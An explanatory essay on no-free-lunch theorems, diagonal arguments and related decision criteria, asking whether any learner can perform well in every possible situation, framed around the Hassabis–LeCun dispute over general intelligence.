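# Can a learner be optimised for every possible situation? The arguments for and against a limit

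## What it means to optimise a learner for every situation

A learner is a procedure that turns past data into predictions or actions. Spam filters, weather models and language models are learners, and so is the rule "expect tomorrow to be like today". Engineers normally fit a learner to some range of conditions, such as email for a spam filter or the atmosphere for a weather model. Philosophers have long asked whether one learner could do well under every condition, including conditions nobody has met yet. The question goes back at least to David Hume's doubts about inferring the future from the past, and mathematicians have studied it since the 1960s. Their answers conflict, partly because people mean different things by "every condition" and by "do well".

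In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly called the AI researcher Yann LeCun "just plain incorrect" for denying that general intelligence exists. The Decoder covered the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, has since set out his side at length. Much of the disagreement is over whether we can conclude much about a finite system from the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

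### Learners, situations and biases

A situation is one complete way the world could be for the learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three mornings there are eight situations, from three tasty bowls to three bad ones. A learner here is a table with one guess for each record it might have seen. There is one empty record before the first morning, two possible records after one bowl, and four after two. Each of these seven entries has two options, so there are 128 possible learners, and the perverse ones ("predict the opposite of yesterday") count as much as the sensible ones.

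A situation can also be a labelling of every kind of bowl as tasty or not. If each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, there are eight kinds to label. For an agent, meaning a learner whose actions change what it meets next, a situation has to be a whole environment, with a response to everything the agent might do.

A weighting gives each situation an importance or a probability. Someone who knows nothing about the cook might give each of the eight breakfast histories a weight of one eighth. Someone who trusts the cook might put half the weight on the history in which all three bowls are tasty. When a weighting expresses belief, statisticians call it a prior.

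Data alone do not determine what comes next. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with an unknown function f that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would say f(0) is 0, because they have f(x) = x in mind. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits the observations equally well and gives 9. Inductive bias, a neutral term, is whatever makes a learner favour some continuations of the data over others that fit equally well. It can be an explicit prior, a preference for straight lines, or a side effect of how an engineer built the system. A learner that gave equal weight to all the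 fitting functions would still give each possible value of f(0) a probability of one in 19 after seeing the other 18 points.

Both situations and learners can be classed by whether they are computable. Something is computable if some computer program can carry it out, with no limit on time or memory. The digits of π are computable, for example. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, in every case, whether a given program ever stops running. A sequence whose nth digit records whether the nth program on a list of all programs ever stops is therefore not computable. Because the definition sets no time limit, a computable learner might need longer than the age of the universe to make one prediction.

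The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) shows that at most a 2^(1−k) share of n-bit strings have complexity of n − k or less. With k = 11, that is at most about one string in a thousand. So if every string counts equally, nearly all have no pattern worth finding.

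Program length depends on the programming language or, in theorists' terms, the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. A language with a one-letter command for printing *Hamlet* makes *Hamlet* very simple. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. "Prefer simple explanations" is therefore not a definite inductive bias until someone chooses the language.

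### Four ways to combine the results

"Performs well across all situations" is undefined until someone specifies which situations count and how to combine the results. Charles Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the standard set-up in decision theory, where the decision maker lists every state of the world that could occur, and anything left off the list plays no part in the analysis. A result about "all situations" covers only the situations in some formal collection, such as all infinite strings of zeros and ones, or all computable strings of that kind.

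Given a list, one comparison is uncontroversial. If one learner does at least as well as another in every situation and better in at least one, it dominates the other, and nobody has a reason to prefer the dominated learner. Dominance rarely settles much, though. Take three learners and three situations, with scores between 0 and 1:

| Learner | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Average | Worst score | Largest regret |
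|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.63** | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.2 | **0.3** |

None of them dominates another, and each comes out best on one measure.

On a *weighted average*, A wins with equal weights, scoring 0.63, but B wins once situation 3 carries more than half the total weight. The result therefore depends on the weights as much as on the learners. C never wins outright, because its score is always three quarters of the way from B's to A's. At best it ties with both, when situation 3 has exactly half the weight.

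Under the worst-case criterion, known as maximin, only the lowest score counts, and B wins with 0.5. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this criterion because it requires no prior. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) calls it "intentionally ultra-conservative", which seems fair because choosing B gives up 0.4 in two situations to gain 0.4 in one.

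*Largest regret.* Regret is how much worse a learner does in a situation than a stated rival, or than the best rival in a stated class. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. The best available scores in the table are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, so A's regrets are 0, 0 and 0.4, B's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and C's are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Savage's criterion therefore picks C. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that minimising average regret instead would pick the same option as maximising the average score, because the best available score in each situation is the same whichever option one picks.

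A learner's regret depends on which other learners are available, so adding one that nobody would choose can change which learner the regret criterion selects. Suppose we add a learner D that scores 0, 0 and 1. D is not the best choice by any of these measures, and A still has the best average and B the best worst case. But the best available score in situation 3 is now 1, which raises C's largest regret to 0.8 and B's only to 0.5, so the regret criterion selects B instead of C. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats this kind of dependence on the available options as grounds for rejecting the criterion. Manski, in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), disagrees because he sees no sound argument that a reasonable criterion must be free of it.

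*Performance in the limit of unlimited data.* The table can't measure this because it shows scores at a single moment, and B might later become perfect everywhere. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) studies learners that see an endless string of zeros and ones and guess each digit before it appears. On his stricter standard, a learner succeeds on a string if every guess is right from some point onwards. On a looser one, it may keep making mistakes as long as the share of its guesses that are wrong shrinks to zero. Both standards allow any finite number of early errors, so a learner that is wrong a billion times and then always right still succeeds. Each learner has a set of situations in which it succeeds, and one can ask whether one learner's set contains another's.

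Unlimited data do not remove every kind of uncertainty, either. Manski gives the example of a survey that some people never answer. A larger sample also includes more people who do not answer, and without some assumption about them, the population average stays uncertain however large the sample is.

### Three claims in one word

When someone says that there is no bound on how widely a learner can be optimised, they may be making any of three claims.

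Complete coverage means that a single learner performs well in every situation. This is a worst-case standard, and whether a learner meets it depends heavily on what score counts as performing well. If 0.5 is good enough, B has complete coverage of the three situations above. But if the scores are shares of correct answers to yes-or-no questions, B may only be guessing. If the minimum is 0.6, no learner in the table covers all three.

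Near-parity with rivals is the claim that in every situation a learner does almost as well as any rival in a stated class. This means that its largest regret is small, and the clinical-decisions paper describes a treatment rule with this property as "uniformly near-optimal across all states". Near-parity can hold where coverage fails, because a learner that does badly in a situation that is hopeless for everyone has still done no worse than its rivals. Whether near-parity is achievable depends on the class. If the class includes every conceivable rival, then for any situation some rival has the right answers built in, and matching the best rival every time would take something close to clairvoyance. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore ask for low regret only against methods that a person could plausibly use.

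Endless improvement is the claim that for every learner there is another that performs well in strictly more situations. Belot quotes an early version from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine". Endless improvement contradicts complete coverage, since a learner that already did well everywhere could not be improved. It also requires an infinite list of situations, because with only three, for example, there could be at most three improvements. Even with an infinite list, a series of learners could add one new situation at a time for ever and still leave most of the list uncovered.

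A good weighted average implies none of the three. A has the best average in the table and nearly fails in situation 3.

None of these claims is about reaching an unlimited score, either. If the score is the share of correct predictions, it can't exceed 1, and noise can lower the maximum further. Sterkenburg and Grünwald allow for situations in which the outcome is partly a matter of chance. Suppose that hot, bright bowls with no smell turn out tasty on 80% of mornings, and that nothing the learner can observe separates those mornings from the rest. The best policy is to always predict "tasty", which is wrong one time in five on average. The maximum score is the same for a learner built only for oatmeal and for one meant to handle everything, so reaching it is no evidence that breadth makes a learner worse at predicting.

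### What each kind of argument would have to show

The arguments that bear on these claims need different kinds of support. Theorems that average over all possible problems hold for particular weightings of those problems, so drawing a practical limit from them requires a reason to think the weighting suits the problems learners actually face. Counterexamples, which are situations designed to defeat a given learner, need no weighting. A single counterexample shows that the learner does not succeed in every situation, but showing that success was possible there also requires a rival learner that does well in the same situation.

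A guarantee about a learner's performance relative to rivals supports the claim that it can do nearly as well as any rival, but only to the extent that the guarantee covers a wide class of rivals and permits little regret. Agents face a further difficulty because an action can permanently rule out good outcomes. A sceptic would have to show that some early mistakes can be neither avoided nor repaired, and a defender would have to show that the agent can learn enough without making them.

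An argument for a limit based on scarce memory, time and data has to show that handling more situations uses up these resources, and roughly how much, because knowing that they are finite is not enough to locate the limit. Experiments can test this directly by adding tasks while keeping the learner's size and training fixed, then checking whether performance on the original tasks gets worse. The record of general-purpose systems is the most familiar evidence and the hardest to interpret, because it covers only tasks that somebody chose to test. Extending those results to untested tasks requires a separate argument.

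## Theorems that average over all possible problems

If every situation counts equally, all learners have the same average score. This is the best-known form of the no-free-lunch theorem, named for the idea that a learner's success in some situations is offset by failure in others. In the 1990s, researchers used counting arguments to prove versions for prediction, classification and search.

### The proof by counting

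The person in the earlier example predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N). The table shows how many wrong guesses three learners make in each of the eight histories. The second and third learners start by guessing "tasty".

| Learner | TTT | TTN | TNT | NTT | TNN | NTN | NNT | NNN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always tasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
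| Same as yesterday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Opposite of yesterday | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |

Each row has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3. Each learner therefore gets 12 of its 24 guesses wrong, an average error of 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the same holds for all 128 possible learners.

To see why, suppose we mark any learner's three guesses right or wrong. The first guess is fixed, so we can tell from the first mark what the first bowl was like. That determines the second guess, so we can tell from the second mark what the second bowl was like, and so on. Each string of three marks therefore belongs to exactly one history. Of the eight strings, one has no wrong marks, three have one, three have two and one has three. The proof doesn't depend on what is in the learner's table, so perverse learners do as well as sensible ones.

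Equal averages also mean that no learner here dominates another, since a dominating learner would have a better average. If "performing well" means making at most one wrong guess, every learner performs well in exactly four of the eight histories, so learners in this small world cannot be improved endlessly.

The same counting works for classification. Suppose a learner has tasted six of the eight kinds of bowl and has to label the other two. The two labels could turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in the last, so its average error on the untasted kinds is again 1/2. The score has to leave out the six kinds already tasted, because otherwise a learner that remembers them would beat one that forgets.

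How we measure error also matters. Suppose a forecaster states a probability each morning, and the error is the distance between that probability and the outcome. Someone who always says 50% has an error of 1/2 in every history, which equals everyone else's average and is lower than the worst-case error of any of the 128 learners in the original example. If we square the error, this forecaster averages 1/4, while those learners still average 1/2. So if the scoring rule penalises overconfidence, there can be reason to prefer one learner even in a completely uninformative world.

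The same argument holds with more inputs and outputs. In Ebtekar and colleagues' example, the 288 quintillion functions that fit the three observations are the 19^16 ways to assign one of 19 outputs to each of the 16 unseen inputs. Whichever output one picks for a particular unseen input, 19^15 of these functions give it. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular output at a particular unseen input.

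A mild restriction does not fix this. Ebtekar and colleagues consider the cubic polynomials, with arithmetic modulo 19, of which there are 19^4, or 130,321. The ones that fit the three observations have the form x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with c anywhere from 0 to 18. These give 19 different values for f(0), so every answer is still possible. Straight lines are a much smaller class, with 361 members, and only f(x) = x fits, which gives f(0) = 0. But the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² also number 361, and the only one that fits gives f(0) = 9. Learning theorists recommend small classes because a learner that chooses from a small class is less likely to fit the data by accident, but that is no reason to prefer one class to another of the same size. The second class looks contrived, but Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the two cases are symmetric apart from our intuitive preference for straight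 lines.

### The original theorems for learning and search

Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, described the result as a conservation law, in which good performance in some learning situations comes with an equal degree of bad performance in others. Wolpert's version, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), is that for any two learners A and B, there are "as many" situations in which A has the lower expected error on unseen inputs as situations in which B does.

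Their set-up is more general than the oatmeal table, because labels can be partly random. A situation gives each input x a probability p(x) that its label is 1, and the inputs can turn up with any frequencies. The averaging is uniform only over the labels, with each p(x) spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A learner that guesses 1 at an unseen x is wrong with probability 1 − p(x), and one that guesses 0 is wrong with probability p(x). Both probabilities average 1/2, whatever labels the learner has already seen for other inputs.

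One of Wolpert's examples compares cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners, with anti-cross-validation. Both methods train each candidate on part of the data and test it on the rest, but cross-validation keeps the candidate with the lowest test error and anti-cross-validation keeps the one with the highest. Both count as learners because they are fixed rules for turning data into guesses, and under the uniform weighting they do equally well on unseen inputs. Wolpert (2020) returned to the example in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. He wrote that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation, but that nobody has formalised the assumption that would justify preferring cross-validation.

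*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved the counterpart for search. A search algorithm tries to find a low value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one point after another. Hill descending moves to the lowest neighbouring point and hill ascending moves to the highest, yet averaged over all functions, they find equally low values after any given number of evaluations. This is because, with |X| points and |Y| possible values, any particular sequence of m values comes up for exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions, whichever algorithm is used.

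Wolpert and Macready count only evaluations at new points and ignore running time, so two algorithms that tie by their measure could have very different running times. The algorithms also tie only on average. One might beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it on many others, but only slightly. Someone who cares about the worst case could then prefer the first algorithm without any view about which functions are likely. Wolpert and Macready raise this possibility and say that very little is known about it.

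Wolpert and Macready also give a formula for when an algorithm does well. Let P(f) be the probability that f is the function at hand. The probability that algorithm a produces the record of values d is the sum, over all functions f, of P(d | f, a) × P(f). The algorithm affects only the first factor, and the world affects only the second. An algorithm does well when it produces good records on the functions that have high probability, which Wolpert and Macready describe as being "aligned" with them. They suggest that years of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced algorithms aligned with the versions of it that researchers care about. I think this formula is more useful than the theorem for the question of universal learning, because it covers every weighting of the functions.

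### Learning from past problems

A learner could use earlier problems to find out what new ones tend to be like, which engineers call meta-learning, or learning to learn. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument applies here too. Suppose there will be N problems, each a function from n inputs to k outputs. Even if the learner discovers the first m functions completely, k^((N−m)n) continuations remain, and each possible function comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them. The proof treats each problem as a single data point and then applies the earlier theorem.

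In the breakfast example, suppose each cook has one of the 256 possible ways of labelling the eight kinds of bowl as tasty or bad. Someone knows the full labellings for nine cooks, and in all nine, hot bowls are tasty and cold ones are bad. If every sequence of ten cooks is equally likely, the tenth cook is still equally likely to have any of the 256 labellings.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an evolutionary version. Each creature in an infinite population has a built-in function on the numbers 0 to 18, and each day it survives only if its function returns the day's number unchanged. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor returns those three numbers unchanged. But if the original population contained all functions in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 passes a test on a new number, the same rate as on the first day. Selection improves on chance only if the original population was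 uneven. Ebtekar and colleagues think real populations were uneven, because simple molecular machinery computes some functions much more readily than others.

This result follows directly from its assumption, since giving every sequence of cooks equal weight makes the first nine uninformative about the tenth. If the weighting favours sequences in which cooks resemble each other, the first nine are very informative. So the result shows that a learner cannot get its first bias from experience, but it does not limit how much the learner can gain from experience once it has one.

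*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) defends a broader version that does not depend on equal weights. Someone can ask what justifies any procedure for deciding whether a formal framework suits a problem, and then what justifies the answer. The paper traces this regress to Hume and to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that we also have to choose the respects in which the future will resemble the past. The regress is harder to escape than the theorem but establishes less, because it shows that justification has to stop somewhere without giving a figure for how well any learner will do.

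### What equal weighting assumes

Some people have concluded from these theorems that fully general intelligence is impossible, according to AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety. That conclusion also requires a justification for weighting all possible problems equally.

Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law as true but argue that its way of adding up performance matters only in a "uniformly random universe". If all histories have equal weight, then even after a million tasty bowls in a row, the chance that the next one is tasty is exactly one half. Uniform weighting therefore in effect assumes that seen data carry no information about unseen data, so it is unsurprising that no learner does better than guessing.

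Possibilities can be treated equally in more than one way. Suppose we give each possible *number* of tasty bowls (zero, one, two or three) a weight of 1/4, split equally among the histories with that number. TTT and NNN then have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six histories have 1/12 each. After two tasty bowls, a third tasty one is now three times as likely as a bad one. The three learners in the table no longer tie. "Same as yesterday" is wrong 39% of the time, "always tasty" 50% and "opposite of yesterday" 61%. Both weightings treat possibilities equally, but a learner can learn from past bowls only under the second. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that philosophers and statisticians gave up long ago on the uniform distribution as an objective expression of ignorance.

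They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who calls people who hold the uniform prior "strongly biased". The prior is meant to express ignorance, but over infinite strings of zeros and ones it assigns probability 1 to the set of strings that no program can compute and in which zeros and ones each make up half the digits in the long run.

In 2020 Wolpert described the uniform distribution as a tool for proving results about other distributions, and he has never claimed that the real world is uniform. He argues, correctly, that knowing the weights are unequal does not tell anyone which learner to use unless they also know how the weights are unequal. In the breakfast example, a weighting that favoured alternating bowls would make "opposite of yesterday" the best of the three.

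Wolpert and Macready also average over all possible weightings. They find that the algorithms again perform equally well, and conclude that the uniform weighting is typical. This second theorem adds less than it seems to, because an average of weightings is itself a weighting, and if all weightings are treated symmetrically, their average is the uniform one used in the first theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all weightings equally raises the same worry as the uniform weighting did, and that anyone who claims all learners are equivalent must justify that weighting. Wolpert says that anyone who claims a learner is good must justify that claim. The two demands are compatible, because neither claim follows from logic alone.

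### Which sets of search problems keep the tie

Search methods still tie on average under some weightings of problems that are far from uniform. Wolpert and Macready point out that they tie even when one averages only over the ways to arrange a fixed list of values among the points. For example, if a coin is in one of three drawers, any order of opening them finds it on the first try in one case, the second in another and the third in the last, for an average of two tries. But if the coin is never in the right-hand drawer, opening the drawers from left to right takes 1.5 tries on average, while going from right to left takes 2.5.

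A set of functions is closed under permutation if it contains every rearrangement of each of its members. When the functions in a set have equal weight, all algorithms tie on every measure of performance if and only if the set is closed. In a closed set, the values not yet seen are equally likely to be in any arrangement, so it makes no difference where one looks next. A set that is not closed contains some function f but lacks a rearrangement g of it. Suppose one searcher evaluates the points in their listed order, and another uses an order in which the values of f appear in the same sequence as the values of g do in the listed order. The second searcher sees this sequence when the function is f, but the first could see it only if the function were g, which is not in the set. The second searcher therefore scores higher on average under a measure that gives credit only for this sequence.

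Such a score may be artificial, so a lack of closure doesn't guarantee that any familiar algorithm has a useful advantage. Still, closure is a strict condition. Temperatures along a road usually change gradually, and shuffling them would destroy that pattern, so the set of gradual temperature profiles is not closed. An algorithm can exploit the gradual change by searching near the coldest point found so far.

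Wolpert and Macready prove their theorem for finite sets of points and values. They consider this enough for digital computers because computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. Even stating the theorem is harder for continuous quantities because, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald note, uniform distributions over general spaces are ill-defined or do not exist.

### Only one world matters

AISafety.info replies to the impossibility argument that a general AI has to perform well in only one universe, ours, and can do badly in universes without our regularities. Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence that real problems are unlike uniformly drawn ones. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, counting the network's size as part of the compressed file. For most of the datasets, the compressed file was well below the size that random labels would need, so they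 could reject with very high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast about AI. The evidence comes from datasets that people chose to collect, and extending it to future data requires induction, but so does any plan for the future. Even so, a learner that beats guessing in our world would do worse than guessing in some other possible world. So no learner can perform well in every logically possible situation, at least if performing well means beating chance on unseen cases.

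The regularity of our world does not determine which learner is best, either. Wolpert and Macready stress that structure helps only if someone knows what it is and builds it into the algorithm. The same world can also contain problems that require opposite rules. "Same as yesterday" works for a cook whose skill changes slowly, while "opposite of yesterday" works for a kitchen where a good cook and a bad one alternate. A learner could try both rules for a month and keep the better one, and it would do well in both kitchens. It would still have a bias, though a broader one than either rule's, because it assumes that the rule that worked this month will work next month.

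### The case of human learning

The counting proof applies to any fixed way of turning past observations into guesses, whether in a brain or a computer, yet people learn a great deal. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the theorems, taken at face value, make general learning and general intelligence "essentially futile", which contradicts experience. They propose assuming that the world has some structure, without specifying which, and favouring simple explanations.

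An argument that rules out something real must contain a mistake, so the comparison refutes the impossibility argument as applied to machines that would match humans. It does not show that humans are general learners in any strict sense. LeCun could accept the comparison and still say that human brains are specialised for the world in which they evolved. The theorem would then imply that people, too, have an inductive bias, which happens to suit their surroundings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Wolpert's description of this good fit as a "rather profound" paradox, and say that their account does not resolve it.

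### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main objection is that the theorems misdescribe many learning algorithms. The theorems treat a learner as a function of the data alone, but many standard methods also need a model that expresses what the user assumes about the problem. A Bayesian method, for example, produces no answer until someone supplies a prior. One can ask whether such a method makes good use of the model it is given, but it makes little sense to ask whether it suits the world in general.

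Sterkenburg and Grünwald's clearest case is empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the data from a set F of candidates. If F is finite and the n examples are independent draws from one source, the expected error of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best one in F by at most √(ln|F| / 2n). With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 1.9 percentage points for a thousand candidates and 2.6 for a million. The bound holds for any source. The reverse method picks the classifier with the *most* errors, and its expected error is within the same bound of the worst classifier's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider it an "aberration" to call the two methods equally justified, and they make the same argument for cross-validation against its reverse.

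This seems to contradict the original theorem, under which both methods have an average error of 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald resolve the conflict by noting that, with a large enough sample, one method ends up near the best classifier in F and the other near the worst. If both still have an error of about 1/2, then the best and worst classifiers must both do about as well as guessing. Under the uniform weighting, we should therefore expect any set of candidates of moderate size to contain no classifier much better than guessing. The perverse method can still have the lower error in particular situations, but when the sample is large enough for the bounds to be tight, this happens only where the two methods have nearly the same error.

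Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind measure error over all inputs, including those already seen, and that they average over datasets that might have turned up, although the learner has only one. The first objection has little force in many realistic cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally common, and fewer than a million examples, leaving out the seen inputs changes the expected error by less than about one in a million. The second objection is part of the old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians, which their calculation does not settle.

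The guarantee is relative to F, so someone still has to justify F. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical slip. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but that doesn't mean they all need the same one. A doctor and a weather forecaster can each defend their own assumptions without first proving that nature is uniform. Those assumptions rest on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, so Hume's circle becomes a regress. This is still an improvement in practice, because people can examine and correct specific assumptions about a problem.

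Neural networks, which are at the centre of the current dispute, fit this picture least well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that a typical network can represent almost any continuous function, so engineers assume very little about the problem when they choose one. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to find relatively simple solutions among the many that fit the data perfectly. Engineers never write this bias down as a model, so they have no explicit assumption to check against a new problem before trying the network on it.

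## Proofs that every learner fails somewhere

A proof by counterexample takes a particular learner and constructs a situation in which it fails. Unlike the averaging theorems, the proof does not depend on a weighting of situations.

### A sequence that contradicts every prediction

For any computable learner that guesses each digit of an endless sequence of zeros and ones, we can construct a sequence that it gets wrong at every digit. We run the learner before it has seen any digits and make the first digit the opposite of its guess. We then run it on that digit, make the second digit the opposite of its new guess, and continue in the same way. The sequence is also computable, since a program can produce each digit by running the learner once and reversing its guess. Mathematicians call this a diagonal construction because it resembles Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite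 sequence. For any list, we can write a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on down the diagonal.

Suppose the learner predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and each digit turns out to be the opposite of its prediction. The counts start tied, so it predicts 0 and the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second digit is 0. The counts are now tied again, so the sequence keeps repeating 1, 0. The learner is always wrong, but predicting the opposite of the last digit would be right from the second digit onwards.

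Every learner in the breakfast table also had one history in which all its guesses were wrong. Here, however, if the learner is computable, the sequence on which it fails follows a rule, so another learner can predict it by following the same rule.

Guessing at random doesn't help much. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, points out that a program can estimate how likely the learner is to guess each digit and then output the less likely one, so the learner does no significantly better than a coin toss. Similarly, if a forecaster states probabilities, we can make the next digit 0 whenever the forecaster gives 1 a probability above one half, and make it 1 otherwise. The forecaster then never gives the correct digit a probability above one half. For a forecaster who always says 50%, this produces 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which is about as simple as a sequence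 can be.

### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam published the diagonal argument in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define by a formal rule how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg gives a simplified version with two requirements for a prediction method. First, if the data follow a computable pattern, the method must from some point on give each next instance of the pattern a probability above one half. Second, the method must be computable. No method meets both requirements, because every computable method has a diagonal sequence, which is a computable pattern whose next instance the method never gives a probability above one half. Some incomputable methods meet the first requirement.

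Putnam's example of a hard pattern was a law that picks out the prime-numbered positions in a sequence. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, and he wanted to count only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes immediately before it. Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law, so an adequate account of those methods had to allow for it.

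The disagreement was about which situations a learner must handle, and this determines whether one learner can succeed in all of them. A deterministic law of Carnap's kind produces a sequence that eventually repeats some block of digits for ever. A computable learner can master all such sequences by trying the possible openings and repeating blocks in order of length and using the first combination that fits. A diagonal sequence still defeats this learner, but it never settles into repetition, so it isn't one of the situations Carnap included. The majority rule fails even on a sequence he did include, simple alternation between two digits.

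Putnam believed that one method met both requirements. In this method, scientists propose hypotheses over time, and we predict with the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, we will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg replies that this is a framework rather than a specific method, because it leaves open where the hypotheses come from. If a program supplies them, the program and the selection rule together form a computable learner, which has its own diagonal sequence.

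### How to build a better learner

Putnam's claim that there is no cleverest learning machine also requires a way to add the sequence that defeated a learner without losing any of its successes. This is easy for a single sequence. In the example, the new learner predicts alternation while the record fits 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and switches to the majority rule if the pattern breaks. It is always right on the added sequence. Every other sequence breaks the pattern at some point, after which the new learner makes the same guesses as the old one. By the strict standard, a learner succeeds if it is always right from some point onwards, so the new learner succeeds wherever the old one did.

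Belot shows how to add infinitely many sequences at once to those a learner masters, provided that one program can generate them all. The new learner starts with the old learner's guesses. After its first error, it switches to predicting with the first sequence on the list that fits the record, and after each later error it switches to the other method. It succeeds if it eventually stops making errors. It can keep making them forever only if both methods fail infinitely often, which cannot happen on a sequence that the old learner masters or on one from the list.

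The looser standard only requires the share of wrong guesses to shrink to zero. For this standard, Belot's construction uses very few of the listed sequences at a time, so the new learner loses at most about 20 correct guesses in the first million digits.

He also proves that every learner has a rival that reverses its every guess and succeeds in a separate set of situations. The reverse of the majority rule, for example, predicts the rarer digit, and 1 if there is a tie, so it is right every time on 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The two rules never both succeed in the same situation, by either standard.

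The case that every learner can be improved is less complete for forecasters, which estimate the chance of each digit when the data come from a random source. The strictest of Belot's three standards requires a forecaster's probabilities for all events, even ones in the distant future, to approach the true ones. By that standard, any forecaster can be improved by averaging it with a mixture of new sources. The two looser standards concern only the next digit, and averaging can make a forecaster worse by them. For these two, Belot proves that each forecaster has a rival that succeeds on a separate set of sources, but not that it has one that succeeds on a strictly larger set.

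### How failures compare with successes

The proofs so far establish only one failure for each learner. Belot proves that failures are "incomparably" more common than successes, in several senses.

On the strict standard, a learner's successes are countable and its failures are uncountable. A set is countable if we can list its members, even if the list never ends. Once a learner has stopped making errors, its own guesses generate the rest of the sequence, so the record up to that point determines the whole sequence. We can list all finite records, starting with the shortest, so we can list all the successes too. Cantor proved that we cannot list all infinite sequences, so the failures must be uncountable.

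This comparison fails under the looser standard. A learner that always predicts 1 succeeds on any sequence that has ones everywhere except perhaps at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Those positions can hold any digits, so even this learner succeeds on uncountably many sequences.

Belot therefore uses another comparison, which we can picture as a game. Two players build a sequence by taking turns adding blocks of digits, each as long as they like. The first player wants the learner to succeed on the finished sequence, and the second wants it to fail. If the first player starts with a million digits that the learner predicts perfectly, the second adds a million that it gets wrong. If the first player then adds a billion easy digits, the second adds enough hard ones to bring the share of wrong guesses back up to a half. The share keeps returning to a half, so it never shrinks to zero, and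 the second player wins.

Mathematicians call a set of sequences meagre if the second player can always keep the finished sequence out of it, and they call the set of all other sequences co-meagre. The set of sequences on which a learner succeeds is therefore meagre, and the set on which it fails is co-meagre. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot gives a version for learners that only have to do better than a coin toss in the long run. The second player can still defeat any computable learner that always gives an answer, by repeatedly pushing its share of correct guesses below a third.

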